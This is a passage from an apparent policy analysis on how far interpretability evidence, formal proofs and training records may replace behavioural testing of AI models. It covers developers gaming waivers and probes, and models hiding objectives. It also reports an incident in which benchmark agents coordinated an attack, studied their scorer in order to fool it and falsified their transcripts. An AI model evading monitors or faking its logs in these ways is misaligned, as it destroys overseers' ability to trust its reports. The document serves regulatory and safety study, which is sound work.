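Omissions are harder to find because the reviewer doesn't know what to ask for. During the 737 MAX approval, a description of MCAS was removed from the draft crew manual, so the FAA board that assessed training needs didn't have a full picture of the system. For an AI model, the reviewer could compare the computing time the developer paid for with the time its records account for. A gap of 8% would be worth asking about, but the comparison would miss a short round of fine-tuning like the one that misaligned GPT-4o.

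A developer can also run the test privately before asking to skip it. Suppose 10% of models would fail the test. If developers asked for waivers at random, 10% of the waived models would have failed. If every developer with a failing model asks, but only a fifth of the others do, the share rises to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2), or 36%, so the request is itself evidence that the model would fail. The reviewer should ask the developer to declare whether anyone has run the test or a similar one, with a penalty for a false answer.

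Thresholds can shift for defensible technical reasons in ways that also benefit the applicant. When the EU introduced on-road emissions tests, it included a "conformity factor" that let cars emit more nitrogen oxides on the road than in the laboratory. The European Parliament asked for a lower factor (European Commission, 2017). Some allowance is reasonable because on-road equipment is less precise, but carmakers benefit if the allowance is generous.

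Boeing's analysis contains a less visible example. Boeing rated one MCAS failure "hazardous", so its probability had to be no more than 1 in 10 million. Boeing's calculation included a 1-in-1,000 probability that the aircraft would be in certain flight conditions, so the system's own failure probability only had to be 1 in 10,000. A reviewer who looked only at the final number would have seen that it met the requirement. JATR objected that the 1-in-1,000 figure came from guidance on choosing flight tests and wasn't intended for this purpose.

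### Why training against a measure weakens it

A probe is useful because its reading usually correlates with the property it should detect, but training can weaken that correlation. When a low reading improves the score, training favours any change to the weights that lowers the reading. The change might remove the hidden objective or only alter how the activations represent it, and the score is the same either way. If the objective also helps the model earn reward, removing it lowers its reward, while hiding it may not. This can happen even if the model doesn't understand the probe or intend to deceive anyone.

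Suppose 10 of every 100 models have a hidden objective, and a probe flags eight of those ten and no others. Of the 92 models that read clean, two have a hidden objective, so a clean reading means a risk of 2.2%. The developer then trains the eight flagged models until they also read clean. If this removes the objective from four and only hides it from the probe in the other four, all 100 models read clean and six have a hidden objective.

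The training has reduced the overall risk from 10% to 6%. But a reviewer who relies on the probe's original record will think the risk is 2.2%, and the probe no longer distinguishes one model from another. The even split is only an illustration, since nobody knows how often such training would fix the fault.

Seth and Sankarapu (2026) want regulators to use more internal evidence, but they acknowledge in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that developers could game it. A developer could train a model to have the representation a probe detects without that representation affecting how safely the model behaves. Hu and colleagues describe the same problem for written reasoning, where monitors miss cheating late in training. Researchers have also evaded internal detectors.

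Choosing among models by their probe readings has a similar but weaker effect. A developer that trains 20 versions and releases the one with the lowest reading has not used the probe in training, but it has still favoured versions whose faults the probe misses. The reviewer should therefore ask whether the readings influenced any decision about the model, including which checkpoint to release.

### Agents that studied their scorer

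A model may also try to find out how it will be judged. In July 2026, OpenAI was running agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a "flag", data that proves it got in. Some tasks were accidentally impossible. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another then found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

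Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without breaking in. But after reading the paper about ExploitGym, they believed the scorer would also check their transcripts to see how they had obtained the flags, so they set out to learn how the scorer worked and how to fool it. METR concluded that this was the main reason for the attack, more than stealing answers. OpenAI hadn't implemented the transcript check.

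Some agents also learned to falsify their own transcripts, so that the transcript showed one action while the agent performed another. About 7% of the transcripts METR examined contained such falsifications. All of them appeared to be small trials, though METR may have missed subtler ones. In every case it saw, the agents reasoned about deceiving the automated scorer, not people.

The incident undermines any substitution that relies on logs a model could alter. The developer should record a model's actions on a system the model can't reach, and the reviewer should check that the developer has done so. The incident doesn't show that models already manipulate their own activations to pass an audit. The agents were trying to complete a task, and they did little to disguise even their written reasoning.

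### What the defences can and can't do

Someone other than the developer can set the pass threshold before anyone sees the results. Seth and Sankarapu want an independent body to set minimum thresholds that a developer and its chosen verifier can't agree to lower. They also want the verifier to publish its findings whatever the outcome. This would stop a developer from moving the threshold or hiding a failure, but the independent body might still choose the wrong threshold. For hidden objectives, it has no collection of natural cases to base the threshold on. A developer that knows the threshold also knows exactly what result it needs to pass.

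Reviewers can also keep a detection method out of training. The ExploitGym agents discussed cheating openly in their reasoning, which is how METR learned their motives. METR isn't sure why they were so open, but suggests it may be because OpenAI tries to avoid training on its models' reasoning. However, a secret method becomes less useful the more it is used. If a model fails a secret probe, the developer will retrain it and apply again. After enough rounds, the developer has in effect used the reviewer's results to train against the probe. To limit this, the reviewer could reveal only whether the model passed and retire each probe after a few uses, but secrecy also prevents outside researchers from criticising the method.

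Several lines of evidence are harder to game than one. If three methods each miss 30% of hidden objectives and their errors are independent, only 2.7% will escape all three. If they all miss the same ones, the figure stays at 30%. Seth and Sankarapu would combine a probe, activation patching and a comparison of the model before and after safety training. These methods test different things, but they could all depend on the same labelled examples, so a mistake in the labels would affect all three. The reviewer should measure how often the methods miss the same planted faults before treating their agreement as strong evidence.

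Another defence is for the reviewer to run the analysis. METR's investigation illustrates what this takes. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 of free computing credits from the company. They had roughly 1,300 very long transcripts, so they delegated much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. OpenAI first arranged a two-day visit, then invited them back twice and supplied fuller data, which substantially changed their understanding. They couldn't query the main model involved. OpenAI also set the dates they could investigate and could redact non-public information.

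METR stands by its conclusions and reports that, apart from the redactions noted in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to them. It also admits that some of its drafting and redaction decisions were affected by worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future. A regulator with a legal right of access would have less reason to worry about this, but it would still need time and staff. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's estimate that a full investigation could take weeks or months. A shortage of specialists may have been one reason the FAA was so little involved with MCAS.

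Random behavioural spot checks are the best defence against a developer that asks to skip only the tests it would fail, because they don't depend on its honesty. Europe's Joint Research Centre piloted a version for cars, and *Joint Research Centre 2017 light-duty vehicles emissions testing* (Clairotte et al., 2018) reports results for 15 vehicles. A sample that small can't show that cheating is rare. Even if all 15 had been clean, the cheating rate could have been as high as 18% (the 95% upper confidence limit).

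Testing a small sample of models can still deter cheating if the penalty is large enough. Suppose a regulator runs the waived test on three of every 20 models, and the test detects the fault in half of the models that have it. A developer with a faulty model then has a 15% × 50%, or 7.5%, chance of getting caught. To make cheating unprofitable on average, the penalty must be more than 13 times what the developer gains from the waiver, so a fine equal to that gain would do very little to deter it.

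The calculation also assumes that the model doesn't recognise the spot check. The regulator could make recognition less likely by following the EPA's example of not announcing test conditions, and by drawing the tasks from real use where privacy allows. Volkswagen's software could recognise a test because the procedure was fixed and public, but a language model can look for clues in anything the testers write.

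## Deciding how much testing a finding may replace

Once a reviewer is satisfied that a piece of evidence is genuine, they decide how much testing it may replace. They can let it replace a test entirely, accept a smaller test, use it only to supplement the full test, or let it count only against the developer.

### Forms of credit

Full replacement saves the most time. It makes sense when the evidence answers the same question at least as well as the test would, as Airbus's unit proofs do. But the reviewer loses whatever else the test might have found, and can't learn whether the evidence would have predicted the test's result.

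A smaller test keeps some of that information. Given the proof that a drone never banks more than 30 degrees, the reviewer could drop the flights that check banking and keep the others. The reviewer could also accept fewer repetitions, though cutting 1,000 episodes of simulated office work without a failure to 100 raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 0.3% to 3%. If the main worry is that the model recognises the test, the last 900 episodes add little, and the testers could use the time to try something different.

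If the evidence only supplements a test, the developer pays for both the analysis and the test, so it has less reason to do the analysis. But each such application produces a record of what the analysis predicted and what the test then found. Reviewers need a collection of these records before they can responsibly let analysis replace more testing.

Under one-way credit, internal findings can block approval but can't secure it. This protects against relying on methods that miss a lot. It also discourages developers from looking, since a company that doesn't search for hidden objectives won't find any that could block approval. The reviewer would therefore have to require the search or carry it out.

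### A worked example

Suppose the model in the hidden-objective request has passed a weak test that 90% of concealing models would also pass. Passing lowers the illustrative risk from 10% to 9.1%. The developer then runs a probe that detects 95% of hidden objectives and wrongly flags 1% of clean models, and the probe finds nothing.

Out of 1,000 such models, 100 have a hidden objective. Ninety of these pass the test, and the probe misses an average of 4.5 of the ninety. All 900 clean models pass the test, and the probe clears 891 of them. The risk is now

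4.5 / (4.5 + 891) = 0.5%

The 95% detection rate is optimistic. Seth and Sankarapu cite rates of 95–99% for Apollo Research's probe, at the same false-alarm rate, but those are shares of the deceptive responses it caught in constructed scenarios. If the probe detects only half of the hidden objectives that arise naturally, it misses 45 of the ninety, and the risk is 4.8%.

The same calculation gives the risk for other combinations, including a strong test that only 5% of concealing models would pass.

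| Internal evidence | No test | Passed weak test | Passed strong test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 9.1% | 0.6% |
| Clean probe, 95% detection | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.03% |
| Clean probe, 50% detection | 5.3% | 4.8% | 0.3% |

With the better probe, waiving the weak test raises the risk from 0.5% to 0.6%. With the worse probe, waiving the strong test raises it from 0.3% to 5.3%. A reviewer who knows how good the probe is, but not how good the test is, can't tell how much the waiver would raise the risk.

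The case for one-way credit becomes clearer if the probe flags the model. After the weak test, a flag raises the risk from 9.1% to 90% if the probe detects 95% of hidden objectives, and to 83% if it detects half. Poor detection makes a clean reading much less useful but barely weakens a flag, whose value depends mainly on the false-alarm rate. If a probe with 50% detection also flagged 20% of clean models, a flag would raise the risk only to 20%. Auditors in the UK's sandbagging game wrongly flagged all three clean models, so a flag should usually lead to further investigation before a refusal.

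### When both checks miss the same models

The table assumes that the probe is no more likely to miss a model that passed the test than one that failed it. If that is wrong, multiplying the two miss rates underestimates the risk.

Of the 100 models with a hidden objective, five pass the strong test, and the better probe misses five. If the two checks miss models independently, an average of 0.25 models pass both, which gives the 0.03% in the table. But some models' objectives might be inactive in any setting that resembles a test. These models wouldn't sabotage anything there, and a probe reading their activations in the same setting would have nothing to detect. If the same five models pass both checks for this reason, the risk is 5/(5 + 891), or 0.6%, which is twenty times the figure in the table and no better than with the strong test alone. If the checks shared only one miss, the risk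 would still be 0.1%.

Overlap matters much less with the weak test, because nearly every concealing model passes it. At worst, all five models that the probe misses are among the ninety that pass the test, which raises the risk only from 0.5% to 0.6%.

A developer could measure the overlap by planting faults and counting how many escape both checks. But by the 3/n rule, showing that no more than 0.25% escape both would take about 1,200 faulty models, with at least one check catching the fault in every model. Showing that a probe misses no more than 5% takes about 60, all detected, and AuditBench already has 56. So a developer might be able to show that one check is good, at least on planted faults, but probably not that two good checks fail independently. Until someone can show that, the reviewer should base the risk estimate on the better check and treat the other as extra protection.

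### The case for requiring internal evidence

Seth and Sankarapu argue that behavioural tests, however well run, can't support the claims of absence that governments increasingly care about, such as the claim that a model has no hidden objective. A model that hides an objective during the tests produces the same results as a model without one. They consider tests sufficient for assessing bias and robustness, and for showing that a model has a capability.

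Their argument is a little too strong. An identical record is still good evidence if very few concealing models could produce it, as with the strong test above. But nobody can measure how many could, so a reviewer cannot show that a particular test is that strong.

They call an assurance "fragile" if an independent party can't reproduce the check, or if the evidence doesn't justify the claim. They examined 21 laws, codes and other frameworks, and found that none gives outside verifiers enough access to check every claim. They had to infer what each framework implicitly demands, and they read the primary text of only four, so the exact ratings are debatable.

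They propose a voluntary pilot with six parts.

1. The developer claims that the model reliably does something in a stated context, such as refusing detailed help with making bioweapons. The verifier must be able to check this on examples it controls.
2. Besides the refusal rate, the developer submits a probe that predicts refusals, an activation-patching result that identifies the components they depend on, and a comparison showing that the mechanism emerged during safety training.
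3. The verifier or another independent body sets minimum thresholds beforehand. The probe needs an AUROC of at least 0.95 on unseen scenarios, and disabling the identified components must lower refusals by at least 1.5 standard deviations. The comparison must show an increase after safety training.
4. The verifier repeats the analyses in a secure enclave, a protected computing environment that keeps the weights and training data hidden.
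5. Both sides fix the computing budget in advance, for example at one day on a single high-end chip.
6. The verifier publishes a report even if it can't reproduce the evidence.

An AUROC threshold of 0.95 for the probe is less demanding than it looks. If the two groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, a probe that just meets it detects only about half of the cases at a 1% false-alarm rate, like the worse probe in the worked example. The reviewer should instead set a minimum detection rate and a maximum false-alarm rate.

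An honest developer could also fail the comparison, because safety training might teach a model to refuse by using a representation of harm that it had already learned from ordinary text.

A bigger limitation is that the pilot excludes the claim that motivates it, which is that a model has no hidden objective. A verifier can check whether a model refuses a request, but nobody has agreed on a set of examples for checking for hidden objectives. The pilot would give reviewers useful experience with internal evidence, but on an easier question.

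Seth and Sankarapu themselves don't think interpretability is mature enough to close the gap alone. They think the strongest objection is that the pilot might replace fragile behavioural assurance with fragile mechanistic assurance, because a probe can give the same result every time without detecting what matters. They chose three kinds of evidence to reduce this risk. Probes and small-scale patching are feasible in enclaves for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but full patching on models with more than about 400 billion isn't yet practical. If the pilot can't produce reproducible evidence, they want governments to ask developers to make less ambitious claims.

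They would also change their minds if, over the next two to three years, testers routinely caught hidden objectives before release without internal evidence. They would do the same if the three kinds of evidence proved no better than good tests at separating aligned models from sophisticated misaligned ones, or if oversight bodies routinely accepted evidence of a careful process as sufficient for claims about catastrophic risk.

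### The case against making internal evidence the gate

Konrad and colleagues accept that looking inside a model is plausibly the most direct way to detect a deceptive objective, but they object to making it the deciding condition for using a system. Someone could understand a hospital's triage assistant perfectly and still not know who would notice if it got worse, or who could switch it off.

They would require six things for each use of a system. The authorisation must cover a defined kind of use. Someone independent must be able to check the outputs. The operator must monitor failures after release, and a named party must be accountable. People affected by a decision must be able to get reasons and appeal. Finally, there must be predefined triggers and procedures for restricting or withdrawing the system.

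Each condition scores 1 if it is present and well enough documented, and 0 otherwise. The overall score is the lowest of the six:

VC = min(v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅, v₆)

If the triage assistant meets every condition except monitoring, its average is 83%, but its score under this rule is 0 and the hospital can't use it. A better probe or more tests can't make up for the missing monitoring. The rule would be hard to meet in practice. Konrad and colleagues cite a review of 692 FDA-approved AI medical devices, in which only 62 (9%) had documents containing a prospective study for surveillance after release.

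A system must meet all six conditions just to be eligible for consideration. This rule is close to one-way credit, but it applies to the arrangements around a model rather than to a finding about its internals.

The rule's weakness is that a documented monitoring plan can score 1 even if it would miss most failures. The rule also doesn't determine how far one kind of evidence about a model can substitute for another. The developer in the hidden-objective request could meet the conditions on accountability, appeals and withdrawal and still ask to skip the test.

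The condition on checking outputs is more useful for that request. Where nobody can check a system's outputs, Konrad and colleagues would not let the system make consequential decisions on its own, but would still let it support a named, accountable person. The reviewer could therefore approve the office assistant to draft emails and propose changes to files, if an employee must authorise each action.

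Neither Seth and Sankarapu nor Konrad and colleagues would let a clean probe secure approval alone, so their papers disagree less than the titles suggest. Seth and Sankarapu want better evidence about the model before anyone accepts the claim, while Konrad and colleagues would limit the harm if the claim is false. A reviewer can apply the second approach today without knowing what share of natural faults a probe detects. But it works only if people can notice the harm in time to stop it, and an employee who approves hundreds of actions a day may stop reading them carefully.

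### What the decision-maker has to understand

The person who signs the approval may not be able to follow any of this evidence in detail. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) worry that deadlines and AI-written documents can produce a coherent safety case that nobody properly understands. They propose that the decision-maker write a personal statement arguing that he or she understands enough to decide.

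The statement covers four subjects: the safety argument, the system and its surroundings, the decision and its consequences, and why this is the right decision to be making. For each, the decision-maker should be able to trace and explain the reasoning, predict how it would change in new circumstances, challenge it and revise it. In the worked example, a reviewer should be able to predict that the risk would rise from 0.5% to 4.8% if the probe's detection rate fell from 95% to 50%.

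Barrett and colleagues allow the decision-maker to rely on an expert for parts of the case he or she doesn't understand, but the decision-maker must say so and justify that trust. He or she must also list what remains unclear and whether the decision depends on it. If someone has measured a probe's errors, it may be harmless not to know how a researcher calculated the probe's direction, but not knowing whether the errors were measured on realistic faults is a reason to withhold credit.

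A small team tried the method over 12 weeks on an imaginary robotics company that wanted to use a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5. The team considered using Google DeepMind's scheming safety case as part of its own. But that case covered use within Google and only very severe harms, which the team took to mean more than $1 billion, while the robotics company wanted to keep losses below $10 million. The team couldn't justify the original plan, so it limited the agent to product development and added controls. It also changed the decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether to invest in more controls and evidence.

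That suggests the reviewer in the hidden-objective case should consider options besides granting or refusing the waiver, such as a limited release while testing continues. But the trial is weak evidence that the method improves decisions, because the company was fictional and nobody took the tests the team designed to check the decision-maker's understanding.

### Credit by type of claim

How much credit a finding should get towards replacing tests depends mostly on what the developer is claiming. On the evidence available in late 2026, a reviewer could reasonably give the following credit.

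| Claim | Formal proof | Interpretability finding | Training records | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A numerical limit always holds, such as a drone's maximum bank | Full replacement of tests of that limit | Supplement | Supplement | A sound method, justified input limits, the deployed weights, and tests of the whole aircraft |
| The model lacks a dangerous capability | None | One-way credit for signs of deliberate underperformance | Supplement; relevant training data justifies extra tests | Testers try hard to get the model's best performance |
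| The model refuses a type of request | None for a large language model | Supplement now; fewer tests once it has predicted refusals in earlier versions | Supplement | Outsiders keep trying to defeat the refusals with new prompts |
| The model has no hidden objective | None | One-way credit | One-way credit | The developer still runs the test, and the reviewer knows the method's false-alarm rate |

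Refusals are probably the best place to start letting interpretability findings replace more behavioural testing. Testers can easily send a model thousands of prompts and compare a probe's predictions with what the model does. By repeating this for each version, they can build up the kind of record that drug regulators want for a surrogate endpoint. Unfortunately, developers have the least need to skip tests that are easy enough to run this often.

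Under one-way credit for training records, evidence that a model was rewarded for cheating, for example, can delay approval until the developer has investigated it. A clean record does not change how much testing is required.

### Access for the reviewer

A reviewer who can't repeat an analysis should be reluctant to let it replace any testing. Seth and Sankarapu grade access on a scale adapted from a 2024 paper by Stephen Casper and colleagues, *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. A reviewer with behavioural access can only prompt the model. "Outside-the-box" access adds documents, and "grey-box" access adds information such as activations and internal logs. "White-box" access also includes the weights, the training data and details of how the model was trained. At the highest level, a state body has access by law.

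Rerunning a probe requires at least grey-box access, while planting faults or repeating part of the training requires white-box access. Documents alone can still support one-way credit, because a developer has little reason to invent a finding that would block its own model.

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly had behavioural access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this isn't enough, especially when evaluators see only the final version of a model. The agents behind the Hugging Face attack, for instance, misbehaved much earlier in development.

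In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a team from METR what it calls employee-like access (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that the six researchers get company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and model architecture. METR can say publicly whether it thinks the redactions are justified.

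METR worked under looser redaction terms for a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. When the British MPs on Liam Byrne's committee asked about the redactions, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland replied on 4 December that the company couldn't give them the unredacted report, and accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify (White, 2026).

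Access can still change an assessor's conclusions. METR drew on extensive private data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

OpenAI followed in November with four outside assessors, named in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project involving six of its staff. They will examine whether training encourages models to subvert controls, whether tests can elicit this behaviour, whether it happens when OpenAI uses models internally, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it.

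Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the terms of a narrower, six-week project. Transluce's staff can use a few models, read their raw reasoning and review selected internal evaluations, transcripts and safety case documents. They can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce says this isn't comparable to employee-level access. OpenAI provides the computing power but doesn't pay Transluce, which will publish what access it requested and what OpenAI refused. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of what OpenAI promised.

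These arrangements could help a regulator check internal evidence, but the regulator would need its own right to see the full findings. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which probably include any model awaiting its first release. The unredacted report goes to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. A regulator that couldn't see it would have to trust both the assessors and the company's decisions about what to redact.

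### Expiry and withdrawal

An approval may remain in force after the evidence for it has gone out of date. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticise AI safety cases that focus on release. In established safety engineering, engineers start a safety case when development begins and maintain it until the system goes out of service.

Credit for a proof or an interpretability finding should therefore lapse when the developer changes the weights. For a small network, rerunning the verifier may take only seconds. Credit for a probe is harder to renew, because the probe's detection rate may have changed and the existing planted-fault models were made from the old weights. If the developer has to make 60 new ones after every update, keeping the credit may take more work than running the test it replaced. Replacing tests will save the most work on systems that rarely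 change, such as a drone's controller.

Credit should also expire on a set date, even if the weights stay the same, because people may connect the model to new tools or find new ways to attack it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* similarly dates its conclusions. It covers four companies' use of AI agents between 16 February and 16 March 2026, based on the most capable internal models they had at the time.

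Permission to skip a test should end early if certain problems come to light. Konrad and colleagues want each authorisation to come with documented thresholds, incident triggers, a named decision-maker and a time limit for acting. For a waived test, the triggers could include a failed spot check, an undisclosed training run, or a drop in the method's detection rate on new planted faults. The developer would then have to run the test. Because that takes several weeks, the reviewer should decide beforehand how customers may use the model until the test is finished.

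If a probe misses a hidden objective in one model, the regulator has reason to doubt every other approval that relied on the same method. It should therefore keep a register of the methods it has credited and the approvals that relied on each.

A developer can restrict or withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. If a developer plans to publish the weights, the reviewer should not waive a test on the assumption that a mistake found in a later spot check could be corrected.
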